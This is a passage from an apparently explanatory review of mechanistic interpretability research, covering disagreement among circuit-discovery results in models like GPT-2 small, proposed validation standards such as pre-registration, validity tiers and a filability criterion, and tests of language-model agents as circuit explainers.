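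Mahale tried several ways to reduce the disagreement. If all analysts scored circuits with the same metric, the flip rate would fall to 59.4%. Standardizing any other single choice would leave it above 70%. Removing size from the claim, so that it mentions only the layers, would lower the rate to 57.3%. Doing that and also comparing only circuits of the same size would lower it to 27.1%, still above the 20% threshold.

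That 27.1% is an average over circuits that behave very differently. The table shows the flip rates for the full claim at some of the sizes, with random circuits of the same size for comparison:

| Connections | Number of circuits | Flip rate | Flip rate of random circuits |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 2,492 | 45% | 73% |
| 100 | 242 | 58% | 66% |
| 500 | 236 | 43% | 14% |
| 1,000 | 380 | 51% | 0% |
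| 10,000 | 2,067 | 0% | 0% |

When Mahale compared circuits of the same size, the average flip rate was 27.5% for real circuits and 42.3% for random ones, so the search does find something about the model. Two analysts who both reported small circuits would still disagree about half the time. With all sizes pooled, real circuits had a higher flip rate than random ones, 73.2% against 67.7%, but this comparison is misleading because a random set of 1,000 connections touches every attention head and MLP layer and so can produce only one claim.

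The study covers one model and one task. Mahale had planned a replication on Pythia-160m but had not run it when the paper appeared in August. Another problem is that the threshold discarded specifications unevenly. It kept nearly every circuit scored by comprehensiveness, which measures how much the output degrades without the circuit, but only 22% of those scored by sufficiency, which measures how well the circuit performs alone. As a result, 52% of the remaining circuits were scored by comprehensiveness, instead of the planned 25%.

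### Different circuits for the same task

Unequal sizes can't explain all the differences between circuits. Chen, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *All Circuits Lead to Rome*, also studied indirect objects in GPT-2 small. They searched for one circuit, then searched again with a penalty for reusing its connections. The two circuits had 1,158 and 1,289 connections and shared only 96, an overlap of 4.1%. Even with everything outside it set to zero, each circuit gave the right name a higher probability than the wrong one on every sentence. Searches without the penalty also produced different circuits. In 20 such searches that differed only in their random starting points, the circuits averaged 987 connections, but only 20 connections appeared in all of them.

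Preferring one name to another is an easy test, though. Chen and colleagues found that three connections alone were enough to get 86.7% of the sentences right. They used another search method to compare circuits chosen for getting the right answer with circuits chosen for matching the intact model's full next-token distribution. The least similar pair overlapped by 6% in the first group and 34% in the second. Chen and colleagues suggest that matching the whole vocabulary forces a circuit to keep connections unrelated to the task, but an explanation of the model's probabilities needs those connections too. The stricter goal made the circuits more alike, although an overlap of 34% is still far from a unique answer.

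In larger models, the choice of search method can affect the circuit more than the choice of task does. Li and Subramani used two ranking methods, and the circuits these produced for the same task overlapped by 23% on average. Circuits that one of the methods found for two different tasks overlapped by 56%.

### One mechanism behind many circuits?

*Many Circuits, One Mechanism* argues that circuits can look different and still carry out the same computation. It uses a copying task in which each prompt has five random words, a target word, ten more random words, and then the first five again, and the model has to produce the target. The researchers divided words into four bands by how common they were in the training data, and added a control condition that mixed the bands. They ran the ACDC search three times per condition on five Pythia models, with 70 million to 1.4 billion parameters,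 which produced 75 circuits.

Depending on the model, circuits from the same word band overlapped by 39% to 80%, and circuits from different bands by 37% to 76%. Using different bands reduced the overlap slightly but consistently. Most of the variation came from repeating the search on new prompts.

To find out whether the differences mattered, the researchers started with the connections common to all five conditions and added those specific to one band. In the largest model, this raised accuracy by 75.6 percentage points on that band and by 73.3 points on the others, or 97% as much. Across the five models, this ratio ranged from 81% to 97%. In all but the smallest model, connections found in at least three of the five conditions recovered at least 99% of the accuracy that the common connections lacked.

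The test seems to have added the rest of a band's circuit, including connections that several bands share, although the paper defines the added connections as those unique to one band. The gains equal the whole gap between the common core and the full circuit, and the paper reports that unique connections close almost none of that gap. The test still shows that a circuit found with rare words works on common ones, but it is weaker evidence about the connections that make each circuit different.

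The researchers also ran interchange interventions on the full models, copying the last token's activation from one prompt into another. In the four larger models, the output changed to the copied prompt's target at least 94% of the time, and the rate was almost the same whether the two prompts came from the same band or different ones. But the reported figures come from late layers, such as layer 21 of 24 in the largest model, where the activation may already have held the finished answer. Gur-Arieh and colleagues used the word "cod" to rule out that possibility in their experiment. If the activation did hold the answer, the result shows that the model stores answers in the same form across bands, but not that it computes them in the same way.

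A control experiment supports the overall conclusion. The researchers trained small transformers on a task with two rules, where a cue determines whether the model should copy a word from the prompt or recall a memorized pairing. They selected six models in which ablating attention heads damaged only copying and ablating MLP layers damaged only recall. Circuits for the same rule overlapped by 79% and worked on each other's prompts. Circuits for different rules overlapped by 21%, and connections specific to one rule didn't help with the other. The tests can therefore detect two mechanisms, at least when they use such different components.

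### Do the circuits make the same mistakes?

If Mahale's circuits were also interchangeable, the flip rate would show only that the search picks one of many equivalent circuits. Mahale tested this by checking whether pairs of circuits were right and wrong on the same prompts. They agreed on 60.3% of prompts, but some agreement is inevitable. Two circuits that are each right 80% of the time will agree on 68% of prompts even if their mistakes are unrelated. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

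$$\kappa = \frac{\text{observed agreement} - \text{agreement by chance}}{1 - \text{agreement by chance}}$$

For Mahale's two circuits, 68% agreement would give a kappa of 0, and 84% would give 0.5. The actual kappa was 0.015, and Mahale concludes that the circuits are not functionally interchangeable.

Many of these circuits can barely do the task. Those with ten connections, a third of the total, were right about 51% of the time, close to the 50% expected from choosing between the two names at random. We'd expect circuits with near-chance accuracy to be right on different prompts, so these differences can't show that the model has several ways of finding the right name. In the copying study, by contrast, every circuit from the four larger models kept at least 80% of its model's accuracy.

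Kappa stayed below 0.05 even for Mahale's largest circuits, which were right about 95% of the time, so guessing doesn't fully explain the low kappa. Another possible reason is that the seed determines which prompts the analysis uses. Mahale doesn't say whether circuits found with different seeds were tested on the same prompts. If they weren't, kappa would be close to zero for those pairs whatever the circuits computed.

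The copying study, *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, also found low kappas. Circuits from the four larger models agreed on 78% to 93% of prompts, yet kappa was near zero for circuits from the same band and 0.15 to 0.27 for circuits from different bands. The researchers take this to mean that the mistakes vary from one search to the next. So circuits that the researchers consider equivalent can have a kappa near zero, and Mahale's result alone can't show that the mechanisms differ.

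In its main comparison, the copying study changed only the words and kept one search method, one ablation method and one threshold per model, whereas Mahale kept the model and task fixed and changed nearly everything else. Copying may also have a simpler mechanism than finding the indirect object, for which GPT-2 has backup heads that can take over. A fairer comparison would test Mahale's most accurate circuits of equal size on the same new prompts and compare their next-token distributions as well as their answers.

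Even if those circuits turned out to be equivalent, one analyst could still report that the model does the task in its early layers, and another that it does so in its late layers. Each would be mistaking the location of one circuit for a fact about how the whole model does the task.

### Several mechanisms within one task

Analysts can also disagree because the model uses different mechanisms on different prompts. Rai, Geva and Yao (2026), in *Data-Driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models*, point out that most searches average each connection's importance over all the prompts for a task and return a single circuit. To see what happens when the prompts need different mechanisms, they mixed addition prompts with entity-binding questions about which object is in which box. The table gives the faithfulness of the resulting circuits in Llama-3.1-8B. A score of 1 means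 the circuit matches the intact model, and 0 means it is no better than an empty circuit.

| Prompts used to find the circuit | Faithfulness on addition | Faithfulness on binding |
|---|---|---|
| Addition only | 0.92 | −0.17 |
| Binding only | 0.12 | 0.60 |
| Half of each | 0.92 | 0.70 |

The mixed circuit does at least as well on each task as the circuit made for that task. Of its connections, 28% appear in both single-task circuits, 15% only in the addition circuit, 55% only in the binding circuit, and 2% in neither. An analyst could not tell from its faithfulness that it blends two circuits, and would describe neither mechanism correctly if they looked for a single algorithm.

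Rai and colleagues looked for the same problem within single tasks. They wrote 32 variants of four tasks, changing, for example, whether a sentence had two or three people. They found a circuit for each variant and tested it on related variants, in up to three models per task. The circuits transferred in both directions for 43 of the 136 pairs, in only one direction for 86, and in neither for 7.

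The 86 one-way pairs are weak evidence for separate mechanisms. Adding three numbers may require everything that adding two does and something more, so the circuit for the longer sum can work on both. Any drop in faithfulness larger than the sampling noise also counted as a failed transfer, even if the drop was small. But some drops were large. In Qwen2.5-7B, a binding circuit found with questions about the first item in a list had a faithfulness of 0.93 on such questions but 0.27 on questions about the eighth. This fits Gur-Arieh and colleagues' finding that the balance of mechanisms changes with position in the list. Rai and colleagues consider their strongest evidence to be the seven pairs that failed in both directions, which came from the indirect-object and binding tasks.

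Chen and colleagues found something similar in GPT-2. When they excluded the three connections that could do most of the indirect-object task alone, their search found no circuit that was right on more than 80% of all sentences, but it found accurate circuits for each order of the names separately.

To address this, Rai and colleagues group the prompts before searching for circuits. They estimate how much each connection in the model matters for each prompt, use a clustering algorithm to group prompts with similar patterns, and then run an ordinary circuit search on each group. In all three mixtures of different tasks, every group contained prompts from only one task, although the algorithm had no task labels.

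Within single tasks, the results were less clear. For the seven pairs that had failed in both directions, the algorithm mostly put the two variants in different groups. In four of the seven, the resulting circuits clearly worked on different variants, compared with two of the seven when the prompts were split at random. For the other 129 pairs, the groups weren't consistently better than random ones.

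Analysts could also disagree about how many groups to use. When the algorithm chose the number of groups within a task, it made too many, so Rai and colleagues set the number to match the variants they had written. An analyst studying an unfamiliar behaviour wouldn't know that number.

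## What standards of validation have been proposed?

When two analysts report different circuits for the same behaviour, they need an agreed way to decide whose claim has better evidence. Researchers proposed several standards in 2025 and 2026, ranging from a full programme of experiments to a rule that authors at least state their assumptions.

### Predicting before looking

A correct prediction is stronger evidence if the researchers wrote it down before they saw the result. Pre-registration lets others check this, because the researchers publish a dated record of their hypothesis, planned analysis and criterion for success before collecting the data.

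Bugaud, in *A Statistical Framework for Mechanistic Claims in Neural Networks*, a paper for the 2026 ICML conference, makes this the first stage of a test called Predict-Intervene-Validate:

1. Predict: researchers derive a prediction from the mechanism, register it, and test it on networks that played no part in the discovery.
2. Intervene: they alter weights or hold activations fixed, compare the results with controls, and check how the effect changes with the size of the alteration.
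3. Validate: they test whether the claim still holds in a new kind of setting, without retuning anything.

Bugaud tried this on Elman networks, which are simple networks that read a sequence one item at a time and carry a summary forward. The claim was about dimensions of the network that stay the same whatever the input. On 300 new networks, 97.8% of the positive predictions were correct, and they included 92.0% of the true cases. Altering the proposed mechanism had the predicted effect in all 393 trials, and the claim held in all 160 tests at 12.5 times the original scale.

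The most reassuring result is that 13 of 15 candidate hypotheses failed to meet thresholds that Bugaud had set in advance. Roberts and Pashler wanted to know what results a theory could not fit, and these failures show that Bugaud's test could rule hypotheses out.

It is less clear how the first stage would work for a language model. Researchers can train 300 small networks, but there is only one GPT-2 small, so they would have to test a claim about it on new prompts instead of new networks. New prompts can easily be too similar to the old ones.

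Pre-registration also doesn't make a badly chosen test valid. Mahale registered the prediction that the claims drawn from two circuits would differ more often than the circuits' answers, by over 10 percentage points. The gap was 33 points, so the prediction passed. But among circuits of equal size, the gap was too small to pass at six of the ten sizes, and negative at five of those six. Mahale reports both results. Registration prevented choosing a convenient comparison afterwards, but the registered comparison was misleading.

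### Grading the evidence

Mechanistic Validity, an online framework from 2026, grades claims that already exist. Mechanistic Validity's *Verdicts* page defines five tiers, each of which includes the requirements of the ones before it:

| Tier | Main evidence required |
|---|---|
| Proposed | A precise claim that could turn out false, and at least one measurement |
| Causally suggestive | Removing the mechanism changes the behaviour more than removing random parts of the same size |
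| Mechanistically supported | The mechanism also reproduces the behaviour by itself, and removing it does much less harm to other behaviours |
| Triangulated | Methods with different assumptions find the same mechanism, which also appears on new kinds of prompt or in another size of model |
| Validated (within scope) | Every part has a known function, a new numerical prediction has come true, and the mechanism fails where it should |

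Two more verdicts are separate from the tiers. A claim is "underdetermined" if the evidence fits a rival claim equally well, and "disconfirmed" if the evidence contradicts the claim. There is no overall score, because the weakest type of evidence limits which tier a claim can reach. A claim with excellent interventions but unreliable measurements stays in the lowest tier.

A claim of validation always applies to a stated model, class of inputs and kind of explanation. *FlyHack* (2026) supports this caution. It stress-tested claims about a visual network with biologically constrained wiring and found that the circuits that met its criterion varied with the trained copy of the network and with how the circuit was represented. It recommends that researchers state both, along with the model family and the intervention.

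The framework's main example of a validated claim is Nanda and colleagues' account of modular addition. This grade looks too generous under the framework's own rules, because the top tier allows no unexplained components. Nanda and colleagues found simple expressions for only 433 of the 512 neurons and didn't explain how the MLP layer turns its inputs into its outputs. Mechanistic Validity's *Verdict Tier 5* page lists multiplication as the tested case where the mechanism fails. But *The Discrete-Log Clock* found that networks trained to multiply also add on a circle, once the numbers are relabelled by their exponents.

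Mechanistic Validity's grades also differ between its own pages. The *Verdicts* page lists the greater-than circuit as mechanistically supported and the docstring circuit as underdetermined, while the *Case Studies* page lists both as causally suggestive. Written rules evidently leave room for judgement, even when the same project applies them.

### Stating the assumptions

Lin and Liu (2026), in *Mechanistic Interpretability Must Disclose Identification Assumptions for Causal Claims*, propose a less demanding standard. They ask researchers to disclose their identification assumptions, which are the conditions that must hold for the evidence to support a causal claim. Suppose a researcher copies an activation into another run and the answer changes. To conclude that the model normally uses that activation, the researcher must assume that the copying didn't activate a pathway that is usually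 inactive.

Under their protocol, researchers state in the abstract whether the paper makes a causal claim and name the strategy behind it. In a numbered section, they list the assumptions and the evidence for each. They test each core assumption, show how their conclusions would change without it, or say what finding would count against it. They also discuss what would follow if the key assumptions failed.

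Lin and Liu audited ten papers that they had picked. None had a section on identification assumptions, although six discussed some of them. In a second audit, two people coded 30 papers, and again none had such a section. Between 19 and 26 of the 30, depending on how Lin and Liu settled disagreements between the coders, treated a score such as faithfulness as support for a causal claim without stating what else had to be true.

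The second audit is weak evidence. The coders read only titles, abstracts and publication details, so they would have missed any section in the main text. This limitation undermines the count of zero in particular, although Lin and Liu argue that the count holds despite it. The coders' agreement on which papers disclosed assumptions was also poor, with a kappa of 0.26. The audit of ten papers included searches of the main text but had only one coder.

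Lin and Liu also apply the protocol to Wang and colleagues' indirect-object circuit. They want the paper to state, for example, that the circuit contains every route to the answer and that patching doesn't activate parallel ones. Their complaint that Wang and colleagues never addressed parallel routes is unfair, because they found the backup name movers, added a completeness criterion to catch such routes, and reported that their circuit failed the hardest version of that criterion. However, a numbered list would have made this work easier to find.

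A paper could also easily satisfy a disclosure rule without good evidence, by listing implausible assumptions and admitting that nobody has tested them. Lin and Liu accept that disclosure sections could become boilerplate and want reviewers to look for substance.

### Comparing explanations by their virtues

Ayonrinde and Jaburi address the different problem of how to choose between two explanations that both look acceptable. They first set four conditions for a valid mechanistic explanation. It must be about the network itself, refer to things that exist inside it, trace a chain of causes, and make predictions that could fail. *Evaluating Explanations* then lists "explanatory virtues", properties that make an explanation more likely to be true.

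Several of the proposed standards apply directly to token probabilities. Accuracy is the probability that an explanation assigns to the data. Precision is how concentrated its predictions are. Suppose one hypothesis gives "Ann" a probability of 0.99 and "Pete" 0.01, while another gives them 0.51 and 0.49. The first is far more precise, but if the model answers "Ann" 80 times out of 100 and "Pete" 20 times, the second is more accurate, with a log-likelihood of −68 against −93. Fruitfulness is accuracy on data that nobody had when the explanation was made, so it corresponds to a test on held-out prompts.

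Another virtue comes from the physicist David Deutsch, who argued that good explanations are hard to vary. If it's easy to patch an explanation whenever a prediction fails, its successes mean little. *Evaluating Explanations* turns this into a score for an explanation $E$:

$$hv(E) = \log(\text{accuracy of } E) - k(E)$$

Here $k(E)$ is the complexity of the explanation $E$. An explanation is hard to vary if no small edit raises the score. Suppose a researcher adds a special rule for questions about pie, and the rule takes 12 bits to write. If it improves the log-likelihood by 5 bits, the score falls by 7 bits and the rule isn't worth adding. If it improves the log-likelihood by 20 bits, the score rises by 8 bits, which means the original explanation was missing something.

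The number of bits in an explanation, $k$, depends on the language used to write it, and Ayonrinde and Jaburi say that how best to measure simplicity is still an open question. They have used explanatory virtues such as simplicity and unification to rate types of method, not individual published claims. Circuit methods rate poorly on unification because researchers usually study each circuit separately. Compact proofs rate well because they reward accuracy and simplicity together.

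### Six scores instead of one

CircuitKIT is a software library that runs a panel of tests on a circuit with one command. In *Circuit Discovery, Evaluation, and Application Toolkit for Mechanistic Interpretability*, Seth, Gosalia and colleagues (2026) chose a panel because changing the ablation can reverse the ranking of search methods on a single faithfulness score.

| Test | What it measures |
|---|---|
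| Causal patching | Whether the circuit preserves the behaviour when signals outside it come from an altered prompt |
| Ablation | Whether it does so when everything outside it is zero or an average |
| Stability | Whether a search on a new sample of prompts finds a similar circuit |
| Robustness | Whether the patching score survives rewording, distracting sentences and other changes to the prompts |
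| Baselines | Whether it beats random circuits, and ones chosen by the size of their weights |
| Generalization | Whether it works on a related task |

The first two tests rescale the circuit's result, usually a logit difference, so that the intact model scores 1 on the original prompt and 0 on the altered one. If the intact model's logit difference is 4 on the original prompt and −2 on the altered one, a circuit with a logit difference of 2.5 scores (2.5 + 2)/(4 + 2), or 0.75.

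The panel would expose a circuit that works under only one ablation or on only one sample of prompts. But some of the scores need careful interpretation. For example, the generalization score is the ratio of a circuit's faithfulness on two tasks, so a circuit with a faithfulness of 0.2 on both gets a perfect 1. Seth and colleagues set no pass marks, which leaves researchers to decide what to do when the six tests disagree.

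More importantly, all six tests evaluate only the circuit, so the scores would be the same even if the algorithm attributed to it were completely false. Palumbo and colleagues' axioms address this gap better because they compare the explanation's intermediate steps with the network's.

### Would other analysts file the same claim?

Mahale's filability criterion is meant for companies that must document their AI systems for a regulator. The company lists every setting that a competent analyst could defend, with a citation for each. It runs the analysis under all of them and uses a fixed program to turn each circuit into a claim. If $n_c$ settings lead to claim $c$, out of $N$ that lead to any claim, then the share of the most common one is

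$$\pi^* = \max_c \frac{n_c}{N}$$

The claim is filable at tolerance $\alpha$ if $\pi^* \geq 1-\alpha$. With a tolerance of 0.20, at least 80% of the settings must agree. The rule is practical because the regulator doesn't have to decide which settings are right.

The loosest tolerance allows frequent disagreement. If exactly 80% of settings give the same claim, two settings picked at random still disagree at least 32% of the time, and Mahale's own study counts any disagreement rate above 20% as unstable. To bring the rate below 20%, at least 89% of settings would have to give the leading claim.

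A company could also pass by making its claim vague or listing few settings. Mahale's circuits with 10,000 connections would have a $\pi^*$ of 1, but so would random circuits of that size, so the agreement gives no information about the model. The criterion therefore needs to include a comparison with random circuits, as Mahale's study does.

### One circuit, two verdicts

The standards would reject different claims, and researchers have tried them on different material:

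| Standard | What it would reject | Applied to |
|---|---|---|
| Predict-Intervene-Validate | A mechanism whose registered prediction fails on new networks | Elman networks |
| Validity tiers | A claim that the evidence contradicts; weaker claims only get a low tier | 13 published claims |
| Disclosure protocol | A causal claim with unstated assumptions, however good the evidence | One circuit paper, as an example |
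| Explanatory virtues | An explanation that is untestable or doesn't trace causes | Four types of method |
| CircuitKIT | Nothing automatically, since it has no pass marks | Circuits in several families of language model |
| Filability | A claim that too few defensible settings support | One task in GPT-2 small |

The indirect-object circuit is the best case for a comparison, because it has gone through both the validity tiers and the filability criterion.

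Mechanistic Validity's *Case Study* places the circuit in the second tier, "causally suggestive", and describes it as approaching the third. The circuit passes on necessity and sufficiency, though both results depend on the ablation. The explanation is also coherent, and its steps fit the order of the layers. The circuit falls short of the third tier mainly because Wang and colleagues didn't test whether removing it damages other abilities. The 87% faithfulness score also has no confidence interval, and other circuits do about as well.

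The leading claim fails the filability test because its share is 0.411, about half of what even the loosest tolerance requires. The analysis attributes the behaviour to early layers in nearly 48% of the settings and to late layers in 44%.

The verdicts differ partly because the tiers apply to Wang and colleagues' 26 heads and the algorithm those heads supposedly run, while filability applies to the agreement among thousands of automatic searches, none of which produced an algorithm. Wang and colleagues could be right about the name movers even if most searches give different results.

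The two standards also call for different remedies. Showing that ablating the 26 heads leaves other grammatical abilities intact would move the circuit closer to the third tier without changing its filability. Filability would improve if every laboratory adopted the same settings, though nobody would learn anything new about GPT-2.

The second-tier verdict needs checking. The 87% is the share of the logit difference that remains after ablating everything outside the circuit. In places, the case study describes it as the drop after ablating the circuit itself, which is a different experiment. The case study also gives a drop of about 1.2, or a third, from removing one name mover, which is hard to reconcile with Wang and colleagues' finding that removing all of them lowered the logit difference by only 5%.

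### Can AI agents do the validation?

Most of these standards require many experiments, so it matters whether AI could run them. Khan, Kohli and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Can Language Model Agents be Helpful Circuit Explainers in Mechanistic Interpretability?* on 84 circuits from the InterpBench models, whose 163 components have known functions. They left out the indirect-object circuits because the agents might have remembered the published answer.

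The agent receives a circuit and example inputs and outputs. For each component, it inspects the activations, proposes a function, plans an intervention, writes the code, and decides whether the result supports its hypothesis. If not, it tries again. Finally, it gives each component one of five labels, writes a description of it, and says what the whole circuit does.

| Measure | GPT-5.4 | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Gemini 3.1 Pro | Qwen3-Coder 30B |
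|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct label | 74% | 79% | 76% | 67% |
| Quality of description (0 to 1) | 0.46 | 0.58 | 0.59 | 0.25 |
| Correct account of the whole task | 63% | 75% | 83% | 25% |
| Code that ran without error | 52% | 93% | 80% | 62% |

Scores on the labels make the agents look better than they were, because 72 of the 163 components are labeled "mapper" and always choosing that label would be right 44% of the time. The accounts of the whole task are also a doubtful measure, since an agent could work out much of the task from the examples without understanding the circuit. The descriptions are the best test, and even the strongest agents got little more than half the available marks on them.

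Khan and colleagues found that the stronger models' first hypotheses usually fitted what they had observed. The agents had trouble during validation, when they planned incomplete tests, wrote code that crashed, or ended without settling the question. GPT-5.4 designed the soundest tests but had the most trouble running them. All four models now have stronger successors, so crashes may already be less of a problem. Bad test design is more worrying, because an agent that plans a weak test can accept its own hypothesis even when it is wrong.

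One remedy is to separate writing an explanation from testing it. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) describes a method for explaining single features in which one model writes a description and a second model uses it to predict the feature's activations on new text. The predictions can then fail for reasons outside the first model's control. But the method only tests whether the description captures when the feature is active, not what the feature does.

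Khan and colleagues also tested agents on a published circuit for adding three numbers in Llama-3-8B, an ordinary language model. Claude Sonnet 4.6 described 8 of the circuit's 10 components correctly, and GPT-5.4 got 6 right and 3 partly right. These results are encouraging, but the agents might have seen the published analysis in training. The circuits in the main test had only two components on average, and in both experiments someone else had already found the circuit for the agents to explain.

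### How strict should a standard be?

Strict standards require a lot of testing, and for some claims they require more than is feasible. *Same behavior, different mechanism* (2026) calculates the minimum amount of testing needed to certify a claim about a circuit. This minimum grows with the inverse square of the gap between the circuit's true score and the pass mark. If the pass mark is 95%, certifying a circuit whose true score is 96% takes roughly 25 times as much testing as certifying one whose true score is 100%.

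The amount of testing needed depends even more on the type of claim. A researcher can show that a particular circuit of 26 heads is enough for a task by testing only that circuit, but showing that no smaller circuit is enough requires ruling out every set of fewer than 26 heads. GPT-2 small has about $10^{28}$ such sets.

Lan and colleagues support shared guidelines but want them to set only minimum requirements, because the field is too young for anyone to know what good practice looks like. They also worry that passing a checklist would make a study look more rigorous than it is. Hu and colleagues don't expect one study to answer every question about a mechanism. They want researchers to return to their principles as evidence accumulates, and to be ready to decide that they were studying the wrong kind of object.

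A more basic objection is that an explanation only has to be good enough for its use. According to *the endgame for mechanistic interpretability*, Neel Nanda now argues for judging interpretability by practical results, even when the understanding behind them is partial. Leo Gao defends the more ambitious aim of finding circuits that are both necessary and sufficient, because he expects deeper understanding to remain valid as models change. *Evaluating Explanations* treats practical usefulness as one of an explanation's many virtues.

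Nanda's view is right for many purposes. If a company uses a circuit to decide which parts of a model to compress, it can measure how well the compressed model works and doesn't need to know whether another circuit would have done as well.

A tool's success is poor evidence for the mechanistic explanation behind it. Researchers have changed facts that a language model states by editing particular MLP layers, but Mechanistic Validity points out that such a tool can work for the wrong reasons. An edit may override a fact at a layer where the model didn't store it. Such an edit is enough for someone who only wants the new answer, but it doesn't show whether the old fact is still in the model, where a differently worded question might bring it out.
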